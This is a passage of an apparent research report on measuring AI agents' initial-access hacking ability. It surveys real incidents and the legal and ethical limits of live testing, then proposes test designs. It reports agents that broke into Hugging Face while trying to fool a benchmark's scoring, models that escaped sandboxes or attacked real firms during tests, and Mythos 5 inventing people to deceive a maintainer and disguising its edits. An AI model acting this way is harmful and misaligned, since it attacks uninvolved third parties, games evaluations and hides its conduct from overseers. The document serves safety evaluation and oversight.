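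The accidental break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reports a similar case involving OpenAI models at Irregular, the evaluation company behind FrontierCyber.

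In the table, "not stated" means that the account named above does not give the answer.

| Event | Who chose the target | Who gained the first foothold |
|---|---|---|
| "Vibe hacking" case, found in June 2025 | Not stated | Not stated, but the intrusions began with compromised VPNs |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Human operators | Claude, after an operator approved the attack |
| FortiGate campaign, January–February 2026 | Nobody chose them one by one; automated scans looked for exposed firewalls | The criminal, with automated login attempts and AI-written tools |
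| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's agents |
| Anthropic, first incident | Claude, because a real company's web address matched the fictional target's name | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Anthropic, second incident | Nobody; the victims installed software that Claude had published | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic, third incident | Claude, after scanning about 9,000 targets | An unreleased Claude model |
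| OpenAI models at Irregular, July 2026 | Not stated | OpenAI's models |

### Operators who picked the targets

GTG-1002's operators began each campaign by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's perimeter, looked for flaws and wrote exploits, often for several organisations at once. In Anthropic's example, this took Claude between one and four hours. An operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approved the attack. Claude then carried it out and gained a foothold. Anthropic does not say whether the operators typically supplied a company's name or an address, so the attacks could have started from position 1 or position 2 in the earlier table.

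Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That figure measures effort, and the operators' share included some of the most important decisions, such as choosing the victims and deciding which attacks should go ahead. The operators also built the software that coordinated Claude's work, and persuaded Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests.

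The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. ARTEMIS made similar mistakes on the university's network.

Unusually, the account of this campaign gives a rough number of targets. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among the 30 or so, which would be 10% to 20% if a handful means three to six. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies. But this is a success rate for people and Claude working together, in a campaign that Anthropic interrupted by banning the accounts. Anthropic may also have missed some successes, since it could see only what the group did with Claude.

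Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic names no victims, publishes no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records, and does not explain how it linked the group to China. It also has a commercial interest in the story, because it recommends AI for defence and describes Claude as crucial for that purpose. But the account is also embarrassing for Anthropic, whose safeguards failed to stop the campaign at the start, and it includes Claude's mistakes. The division of labour it describes is plausible, but the claim that this was the first attack of its kind is based on what one company could see.

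An assumed-breach test would have left out most of what Claude did for GTG-1002 before the group gained a foothold. It would have better suited the "vibe hacking" attacker, who started with internal access through compromised VPNs and directed the AI more closely. Anthropic discovered the two cases only about three months apart, and the difference between them may reflect what each attacker already had more than any improvement in the models. Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 later passed its access to other teams, who would then have started inside the network, as an assumed-breach test does.

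### Six hundred firewalls with weak passwords

AWS reports that the FortiGate criminal scanned the internet for the firewalls' management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on devices that required only a password to log in. The criminal did not need to find any flaws in the firewalls. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this method worked on more than 600 devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day.

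AI made up for the attacker's limited skill, which AWS rates as low to medium. AWS found AI-written software for scanning, sorting stolen data and connecting to victims' networks. The AI supplied plans and programs, but a person ran the operation, unlike a case where an agent breaks in by itself. That difference mattered little for an attacker who wanted as many victims as possible, because repeating a simple attack across thousands of devices requires reliable software more than judgement about any one target.

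The firewalls were also good footholds because their settings contained logins and a map of the network behind them, which the attacker used to connect to the victims' internal networks. In several organisations, the attacker took over Active Directory and then targeted the backup servers, which often happens before a ransomware attack. At one victim, the attacker gave an AI service the complete internal layout and working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. Tests that start at position 5 or 6 measure this kind of help, although few give the agent such a complete map.

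The attacker usually failed against better-defended targets. The attacker's own notes list patched services, closed ports and flaws that did not affect the version in use. AWS says that the AI produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt them when conditions differed from the plan, repair a failed exploit or prepare a custom one. After such failures, the attacker moved on to easier victims.

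Moving on was the right decision for an opportunist, as the earlier calculation about ten failed hours at one company suggests. But because the person running the commands gave up early and was often the limiting factor, these failures are weak evidence of what AI can do against a strong perimeter. The Astra models repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, so a similar criminal with a newer agent might get further.

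AWS could describe the failures because the criminal had left attack plans and victims' details on a publicly accessible server. Few accounts of real attacks include such records. More careful criminals don't leave their notes in public, and they may also be better at breaking in. AWS also published the addresses of two servers the attacker used, so other defenders can check their logs.

Even this account doesn't give an access rate. AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried, and some of the 600 belonged to the same organisation or to a company that managed networks for others. The AI-written plans included expected success rates, but AWS doesn't compare them with the actual results.

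Another case of one person attacking many organisations became public in late February 2026. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry on findings by the security company Gambit Security, describes an operator who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The scale suggests that AI saved a lot of labour. But counting the case as evidence that AI gained access would require knowing how the operator first entered each agency.

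### The agents that chose Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face themselves. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit flaws in software, and many of them had impossible tasks. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets or solutions relevant to those tasks.

Accounts of the agents' exact motive differ. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI invited staff from the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored its answers, so that they could fool it.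 On either account, the agents chose Hugging Face for what it might contain, not because it looked easy to enter. In that respect they were more like the rival who wants Calder's pump designs than the extortionist who will take any company.

On 10 July, one agent found working logins for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Most AI tests include no leaked credentials for an agent to find. The logins gave the agents only ordinary customers' rights, so the agents also had to find unknown flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets to get inside. By 11 July, they were running commands on those servers.

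In under 13 hours, the agents went from one server process to administrative or similar control in several of the company's clusters (groups of machines that run its services). Over the whole attack, they ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets, obtained credentials for the company's VPN and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions. These actions were all part of one attack, so the count doesn't show how many organisations the agents would have had to try before getting into one.

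The agents also broke into systems to use in the attack, which ATT&CK classifies as Resource Development. OpenAI reports that they took control of a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and launched part of the attack from there. They also used a leaked login to store files in somebody's account on another service.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers tampered with public models or datasets, but the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents gained nothing from the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

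A test of one agent would probably have underestimated this attacker. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. The AI tests described earlier generally measure one agent, or a small team under one supervisor. However, a criminal who wanted to use as many agents would have to pay for hundreds of long runs, and OpenAI does not say what they would have cost.

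This case is better supported than the others because the victim and the agents' owner investigated separately at first. Hugging Face described the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

The outside review was less independent than its title suggests. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could remove information that was not already public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the dates the reviewers could examine. These limits matter more for questions about the agents' motives and OpenAI's response than for the break-in itself,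 which the victim had already reported.

### Break-ins that Claude mistook for part of a test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular had left the connection open. The models' task was to capture a flag, and their instructions didn't limit where they could look for it.

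In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company whose web address matched the target's name. The model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. This resembles an attack from position 1, in which the attacker has only a company's name, except that the matching address made the website easy to find. The model also had reason to expect a way in, as in any capture-the-flag contest.

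Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, thinking that the registry was part of the exercise. It was not targeting any real organisation, but fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. None of the six starting positions describes this attack, because the victims downloaded the package themselves. Some access brokers also gain footholds this way, by infecting whoever downloads a fake program, so a test with one fixed target leaves out a method that real criminals use.

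The third model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's public application. It did its own reconnaissance, target selection and initial access, and no benchmark or range described so far requires all three. It stopped after working out that the company was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising the same thing.

All three models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords or services that required no login, which limits what the cases show about strong perimeters. But two of the victims had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. An attacker who wanted to stay in those networks might have had plenty of time to do so.

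OpenAI's models broke into a real website during a test at Irregular on 29 July, according to CyberScoop. A misconfiguration had again given the models internet access, and they found and used credentials for the site. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents two days earlier. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other AI companies in the same test environment, which may include Anthropic's. In the same month, AISI reported harmful actions by agents in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access.

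### Successes without a count of failures

These incidents show that AI agents can gain initial access to real organisations, sometimes without a person choosing the target or approving the attack. They can't be used to estimate how often an agent would succeed because they include few organisations that kept the attacker out, as with the investigators' case collections described earlier.

Anthropic's figures are the closest to a count of attempts, but they don't give an access rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never involved an attempt on a real system, so the ratio mainly reflects how rarely the misconfiguration led to a break-in. Anthropic reported the runs in which Claude got in, but did not say whether Claude attacked a real organisation and failed in any others.

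One victim among 9,000 scanned targets is about 0.01%. But scanning a target is much less than attacking it, and Anthropic doesn't say how many the model attacked. The search also ended with its first success, which tends to make the rate look higher than it is. Even if the search had been a fixed length, one success in 9,000 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. If an attacker scanned 100,000 similar targets, the expected number of victims would therefore range from less than one to about 60.

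Which cases become public also depends on who can detect them. Anthropic and OpenAI can examine records of how people and agents use their models. Nobody has such records when a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computers, and Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence what kind of model had attacked it. Deliberate attacks with open models are therefore likely to be missing from this list or counted as ordinary intrusions in other companies' statistics.

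### Eight possible AI agents in eight million attempts

A honeypot can record failed and unfinished attacks as well as successful ones, so it might supply the missing counts. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes one that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built to detect AI agents among ordinary attackers. The honeypot imitates a server with a remote login and gives the attacker hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. It also times the attacker's responses to help tell AI agents from other visitors.

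Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months and identified eight potential AI agents. Its dashboard later showed a total of 16,629,593 interactions.

The ratio of eight agents to eight million attempts may greatly understate AI agents' share of the attackers, because one ordinary program can make thousands of attempts. The trial also took place in 2024, before any of the incidents described here. The eight are only "potential" agents, because a person could have followed the hidden instructions out of curiosity.

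The honeypot would miss a capable agent that ignored the instructions or recognised the decoy. It would also classify AI-written attack software as an ordinary program, since no language model reads the server's replies while the software runs. Most of the attackers in this section would probably never have visited such a server. GTG-1002 attacked organisations its operators had picked, the FortiGate criminal looked for one brand of firewall, and OpenAI's agents went after a company they thought had useful data. The Claude model that scanned 9,000 targets might have come across a honeypot, but only if it was looking for that kind of service. A low count is therefore some evidence about AI agents that try random remote logins, but very little about those that choose their targets.

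## Legal and ethical limits on testing agents against the live internet

Evaluators could easily collect the missing failures by having an agent attack a few hundred companies and recording the results, but this would be a crime in most countries without every company's consent. Evaluators can also end up attacking third parties without planning to, as AISI discovered in July 2026.

### Unauthorised access in US and UK law

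The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information. This covers practically every machine connected to the internet. Intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a program or command is a separate offence. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person either is or is not entitled to access a computer or an area within it, whatever their purpose, and on that reading good intentions do not make unauthorised access lawful.

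The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* goes further in one respect. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function while intending to access a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person does not have to succeed or have a particular computer in mind. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by somebody who means to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so. Neither country's statute has a general exception for research.

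Laws against unauthorised access cover an agent's failed attacks as well as its successful ones. In the UK, a failed attempt to log in can be a complete offence, and the US statute also punishes attempts. An evaluator who attacked 100 companies without consent and got into three might have committed 100 offences.

### Reading, scanning, checking and exploiting

The steps towards a foothold differ in legal status. The table shows roughly each step's status in the two countries when the owner has not consented.

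| Act | What the tester does | Legal position without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scan databases | Looks up Calder's systems in Censys or Shodan | Generally lawful, because the tester contacts only the search engine |
| Scanning | Connects to Calder's public addresses and records the replies | Common and rarely prosecuted, but not fully settled |
| Checking for a vulnerability | Reads a version number, triggers the flaw harmlessly or tries a default password | Disputed if the tester reads only what the server shows everybody; probably criminal if the tester triggers the flaw or gets past a login |
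| Exploiting | Uses a flaw or password to gain control or data | Criminal |

In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia held that a port scan had not violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because it had caused no damage. The phrase "any function" in the UK's Computer Misuse Act is broad enough to include a server's reply to a scanner. The usual defence of scanning is that a company with a public website implicitly allows strangers to connect to it.

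That implied permission is narrow. In 2005, a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, under section 1, although he had taken nothing and done no damage. He had donated to a charity appeal online, begun to suspect that the site was a fraud, and tested it by requesting an address it was not meant to serve.

An evaluator can study much of an agent's external reconnaissance without anyone's consent, but needs consent to test whether the agent can use what it finds to gain a foothold. The checks that best confirm a flaw also carry the most legal risk, because they usually have to trigger the flaw.

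### Protection for good-faith research

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. The policy does not change the statute. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and companies can still sue.

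An AI evaluation fits the policy awkwardly because its purpose is to find out what the agent can do, and finding the flaws at Calder is only a means to that end. An evaluator who reported every flaw promptly would have a better case, but could still struggle to meet the policy's "solely" requirement.

British researchers have been asking for a legal defence since at least 2020. Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, argued in *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* that the 1990 Act inadvertently criminalises legitimate vulnerability research. He and colleagues proposed a defence as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers had rejected a similar amendment in January 2025 because they thought criminals might exploit it.

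The government changed its position in December 2025. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the government promised in May 2026 to include reform of the Act in the National Security Bill. That promise does not give evaluators a defence in court. A National Security (State Threats) Bill reached Parliament on 9 June, but Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as concerning organisations involved in foreign threats, and the summary does not mention the Computer Misuse Act.

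Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) explains that Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 already protects good-faith security work even when the researcher has no explicit permission. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities, and must report them immediately. They must not install malware or overload a service, and they have 10 days after the owner fixes the problem to delete any data they obtained.

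These conditions would cover a careful check of Calder's gateway better than a full attack. An agent that left itself a way back in would probably break the ban on malware, and one that went on to the design server would go beyond finding the first flaw. The law also can't protect a researcher in Lisbon from prosecution in another country if the target's server is there.

Bug bounty programmes consent in advance to testing, but only within their rules. Some ban automated scanners, and one programme with such a ban removed XBOW. Others permit automated tools that stay below a set request rate. Programmes commonly forbid testers to deceive staff, disrupt services or look at other customers' data, and many require them to stop once they have shown that a flaw is real. An agent that follows these rules may therefore have to stop just as it gains a foothold.

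### Whose consent an evaluator needs

Calder can consent only to attacks on systems it controls. Section 17 of the UK Computer Misuse Act treats access as unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that access or has consent from somebody who is. If Calder's dealer portal is on shared hosting, Calder can let an agent test the portal's own pages, but the server belongs to the hosting company and also holds other customers' websites. An agent that took control of the whole server could read the data of businesses that did not know about the test.

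The same problem arises if a supplier runs Calder's mail login or remote-access gateway. Some large cloud companies publish rules that let customers test their own systems without asking first, but a small supplier may have none. Consent can also go out of date, because a rented cloud address may pass to another customer before the agent attacks. The simplest way to stay within the law is to leave suppliers' systems out of scope, as the university that tested ARTEMIS did.

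Measuring an access rate would require consent from many companies and their suppliers. If the true rate is 5%, as in the earlier example, an evaluator needs about 460 companies to measure it to within two percentage points. If each company relies on five suppliers, and each supplier independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, only about a third of willing companies can offer their whole perimeter for testing, so the evaluator would have to start with about 1,400. The companies that remain would tend to be those that run their own systems, so the result might not apply to companies like Calder.

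### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI had not asked outsiders for consent because it did not expect its agents to attack them. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents worked on isolated virtual machines but had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full capabilities.

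Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
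| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

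In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files to real people, and one recipient who suspected malicious code opened the file only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

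The agent tried to get in by deceiving people and tampering with software that others rely on. AISI's ranges leave out both routes, so the incident is one of the few pieces of evidence about how an AI agent uses them. Mythos 5 tried them unprompted, and one maintainer was not fooled. Too few people were involved to show how often such attempts would work.

AISI found several causes. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people. An error in some prompts led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended limits, although others went out of bounds even with correct instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reviewed that decision soon enough. It had some warning, having reported on 21 July that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

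Nobody was watching the runs live. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed traffic to Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. They briefed the NCSC the same day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted.

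AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making changes with the NCSC's support. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Internet access used to be standard in cyber tests, but staff now have to justify it for each evaluation. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December, ran without internet access.

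AI developers have made similar changes. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI promised to review outside testers' requests for internet access. After a separate incident in September, OpenAI began training its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to the same article.

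Fully disconnecting an agent from the internet is difficult. When OpenAI told its most powerful models to break out of new restrictions, some escaped their sandboxes by exploiting a series of software bugs. The company also considers complete isolation infeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Evaluators who turn off internet access still need to monitor the agent as it runs.

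### Who answers for an agent that leaves its scope

Nobody can prosecute an AI agent, so the people and organisations around it have to take responsibility. In AISI's case, these include the developers who trained the models and AISI itself, which wrote the task, opened the connection and switched off the filters. AISI accepted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

The criminal offences described above are hard to apply to such an accident. Under section 1, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A researcher who points an agent at a simulated network does not intend it to access GitHub users' computers. The main US offence also requires intentional access.

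Liability for recklessness under section 3 is a more realistic risk, at least where an agent impairs somebody's computer. Before July 2026, an evaluator could plausibly claim not to have foreseen that an agent would attack strangers, but anyone who repeated the same arrangement today would find that much harder to argue. That history would also help a victim suing for negligence, because the claim would depend largely on whether the evaluator had taken reasonable care. There is little case law on AI agents to settle either question.

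UK policy since the incident has concentrated on learning from accidents. In October, the AI minister announced plans for identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and later legislation will set the details.

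The UK government will also consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. But *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) describes a commitment about insecure products, which would not obviously cover a test that went wrong. For now, evaluators and developers can at least agree in their contracts who may grant internet access, who must watch the agent and who will notify and compensate any victims.

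### Research ethics for an agent that chooses its own actions

Computer researchers already have ethical rules for studies that affect people who never agreed to take part. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the principles of medical research to computing. It asks researchers to respect the people affected and normally get their consent, to weigh likely harms against benefits, to share the burdens fairly, and to obey the law and be open about their work.

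Internet scanning is a well-established exception to the norm of getting each owner's consent, because nobody could ask the owners of billions of addresses. Many researchers have followed guidelines published in 2013 with ZMap, a fast scanning tool. Under these guidelines, researchers should send no more traffic than they need, explain who they are and what they are doing, and offer an easy way to opt out.

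The customs of internet scanning work because a scanner sends every machine the same small request, which researchers can test beforehand. A harmless-looking request from Censys still triggered a bug in some Juniper routers, but Censys knew which request was responsible and could stop sending it. Nobody can review an agent's actions beforehand, because the agent chooses them during the run.

Telling an agent to avoid harm is not a reliable substitute for that review. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated AISI's evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Stating plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express (*UK’s AI safety institute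 finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026).

The targets in these experiments were simulated, and Mythos 5 often concluded that they were, but its justifications were invalid. In July, it had used invalid justifications to reach the same conclusion about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

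The customs of identifying oneself and letting others opt out are also hard to follow. AISI could label its own internet address, but its agent used Tor and invented people. A label would also warn Calder's defenders that they were seeing a test, which could change how they responded. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no chance to opt out. If a company does opt out, the evaluator can block all direct traffic to its addresses, but the agent might still write to one of its employees through GitHub.

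The Menlo Report's concern for fairness also applies here. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and in July strangers had to spot and reject the attack, while AISI and the developers learned from it.

The general principles therefore still apply to agents, but the customs that let scanners run without asking for consent do not. Those customs could cover an agent that can send only a fixed set of harmless requests, though such an agent could not break in. Having a person approve every action would also help, as AISI did in one part of its exercise on its own platform, but the result would then describe the agent and its supervisor together.

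### What evaluators may learn too late

Criminals ignore these limits. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 argues in Computer Weekly that UK law exposes researchers to criminal risk for work that their adversaries do freely. Malik is writing about defensive research, but the point also applies to evaluators. An extortionist can try a new model on thousands of real companies and may learn within days whether it can get in, while evaluators with the same model might not find out until victims come forward.

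This argument has some support so far. A Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company, and Anthropic learned of it only by reviewing old evaluation runs.

Cutting off internet access also makes low scores harder to interpret. An offline agent can't look for a leaked password, search Censys or download a tool for an unfamiliar gateway unless the testers supply a substitute. If it then fails to get in, the reason may be that it lacked skill or that it lacked online resources available to real attackers.

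The risk of learning late what agents can do does not justify testing them on companies that haven't agreed to it, because the tests would endanger the same companies that an earlier warning would help. Uncontrolled tests on the live internet also produce poor data. The 19 actions that AISI's agents took against real targets can't be used to calculate an access rate, because nobody had defined the targets, counted the attempts or decided beforehand what would count as success.

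Simulations let evaluators recover some of the lost information without real victims. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such tests can give warning of a new model's behaviour, but they cannot show whether a real maintainer would have accepted the code.

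## Test designs that could approximate the first stage

Evaluators can test much of what an inside start leaves out without attacking anyone who hasn't consented. Eight designs could help, each covering a different part of the first stage. Some need only small changes to existing ranges, while the most complete would take years to build by hand.

### One range, two starting positions

Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and one inside. Running the same agent from both would show how much its success drops when it has to break in first, on an otherwise identical network.

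If an agent takes over the network in 11 of 12 runs from inside but only 3 of 12 from outside, testers still need to know how many outside runs gained a foothold. If only four did, the perimeter was the main obstacle. If eleven did, the agent could break in, but it probably ended up in a worse position than testers would have given it, or ran out of compute. AISI has found that raising the compute limit changes the capability it measures, so an outside run should have a full compute budget for the work after entry, in addition to what the agent uses to get in.

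Twelve extra runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $2,000. Building a realistic set of external hosts would cost more, and the range may not stay useful for long. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that after models solved Zero Energy on its first use, AISI warned that models might beat new ranges before the ranges were finished.

The agent still gets one company and its addresses, so this design tests neither target selection nor most of the search for exposed systems. The outside score also depends on how hard the builders make the external hosts to breach. Nearly every run might succeed against a neglected web server and perhaps none against a fully patched gateway, so either result would be weak evidence about Calder.

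### A sealed internet of fictional companies

A more ambitious test would put many fictional companies on an isolated imitation of the internet. The agent would start with their names and use simulated registration records, websites and scan databases to decide which to attack. The records would contain errors at roughly the rates researchers have measured, and most of the companies would have no known way in. This design would restore reconnaissance, target selection and the decision to give up.

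Some existing exercises and ranges include parts of the first stage. Standoff 365's *Standoff 11*, an exercise with an invented nuclear company, listed an outer and an inner perimeter and put certain networks and accounts out of bounds. But it also supplied address ranges, which removes much of the search for targets. Standoff 365's *International Standoff 17 Cyberbattle* had several energy companies in a fictional country.

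Both ranges in *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on AI defenders, include a certificate misconfiguration that SpecterOps had documented in most real companies' certificate systems. Using this evidence is sensible, but with only two ranges, a weakness found in most companies ends up in every simulated one. If the builders simulated 50 companies, they could include it in 30 and leave it out of the rest.

A test can match measured rates and still be unrealistic. Suppose a fifth of exposed systems are vulnerable and each company has ten exposed systems. If the vulnerable ones are scattered at random, about 89% of companies (1 − 0.8^10) will have at least one. Concentrating them in the worst-run companies could leave only 20% of companies with any, which would make the test much harder for an agent.

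The agent may also realize that the internet is simulated. In April 2026, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name. An agent that knows it is in a test has reason to expect that a way in exists, so it may keep trying after a criminal would have given up.

Sealing the network is difficult too. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers that were blocked targeted the range's own infrastructure and the defender's machine until the researchers added explicit limits to the attackers' instructions. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Meta and Google have each disclosed an escape from a test environment, and that Irregular was running the evaluation in several of the year's incidents. The isolation therefore can't depend on the agent following instructions.

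This design would probably take the most work of the eight. Zero Energy took five months to build, and at that pace one team would need about 20 years to build 50 networks. Most would have to come from a generator like the one that produced 30 of MHBench's networks.

### Choosing targets from old scans

Evaluators can test target selection without building a network. They can give the agent old scan records of real systems, ask which ones it would attack, and compare its choices with what later happened to those systems. Because the agent never contacts a host, this design avoids most of the legal problems of live testing.

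If attackers later broke into 20 of 1,000 recorded systems, an agent that picked 50 at random would include one of them on average. An agent whose 50 picks included eight would do eight times as well as chance. Evaluators could also use outcomes that are easier to observe than break-ins. For example, an agent could see the first day of IPinfo's records of the PHP2Shell fix and predict which sites would still lack the fix two weeks later.

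The test needs little beyond the data and some computing, but it leaves out the attack itself and any further probing that an attacker would do before committing. The scoring may also be unfair, because investigators know about a break-in only if criminals attacked and somebody noticed. An agent would therefore score well for imitating past criminals but get no credit for finding a better target. Information about the victims may also be in a model's training data, so the outcomes should be more recent than that data. Because the agent's answers amount to a list of promising real targets, evaluators should keep them private while any of the systems are still vulnerable.

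### Consenting organisations, copied or live

A company that agrees to a test can let evaluators copy its perimeter. In a similar test, AISI attacked a staging copy of its own research platform, although its agent started inside. AISI reports that the findings applied equally to the live platform, and the test disrupted no real users.

A copy of a real company's network preserves the old software and odd settings that fictional companies tend to lack, but it may omit the easiest way in. Evaluators who work from the company's own list of systems will miss forgotten servers, so they should also scan the company from outside. They also have to remove real data and passwords. If they replace every password with a different one, a password reused on two systems will no longer open both, and the copy loses a real attack route. Much of the cost is staff time spent on such details. Since an attack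 that works on the copy will probably work on the original, the company needs time to fix its flaws before anyone publishes the results.

To test the real perimeter, evaluators can send all of an agent's traffic through a gateway they control. The gateway allows connections only to systems whose owners have agreed, limits the rate of requests, records everything and can cut the agent off. The university test of ARTEMIS had some of these features, since all traffic went through a VPN and people watched every session.

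Unlike a copy of a company's systems, a live test includes real defenders. But an approved mail server might deliver a deceptive message to a stranger, so people have to watch what the agent does as well as where its traffic goes. At $60 an hour, roughly what the professionals in the ARTEMIS study cost, watching ten hours of testing at each of 50 companies would cost $30,000. The test would usually exclude suppliers' systems and systems the company has forgotten. The gateway can also lower the agent's score, because the agent may conclude that a target is offline when the gateway has blocked its request. Evaluators should therefore count blocked requests separately from failed attacks.

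### Changing the target between runs

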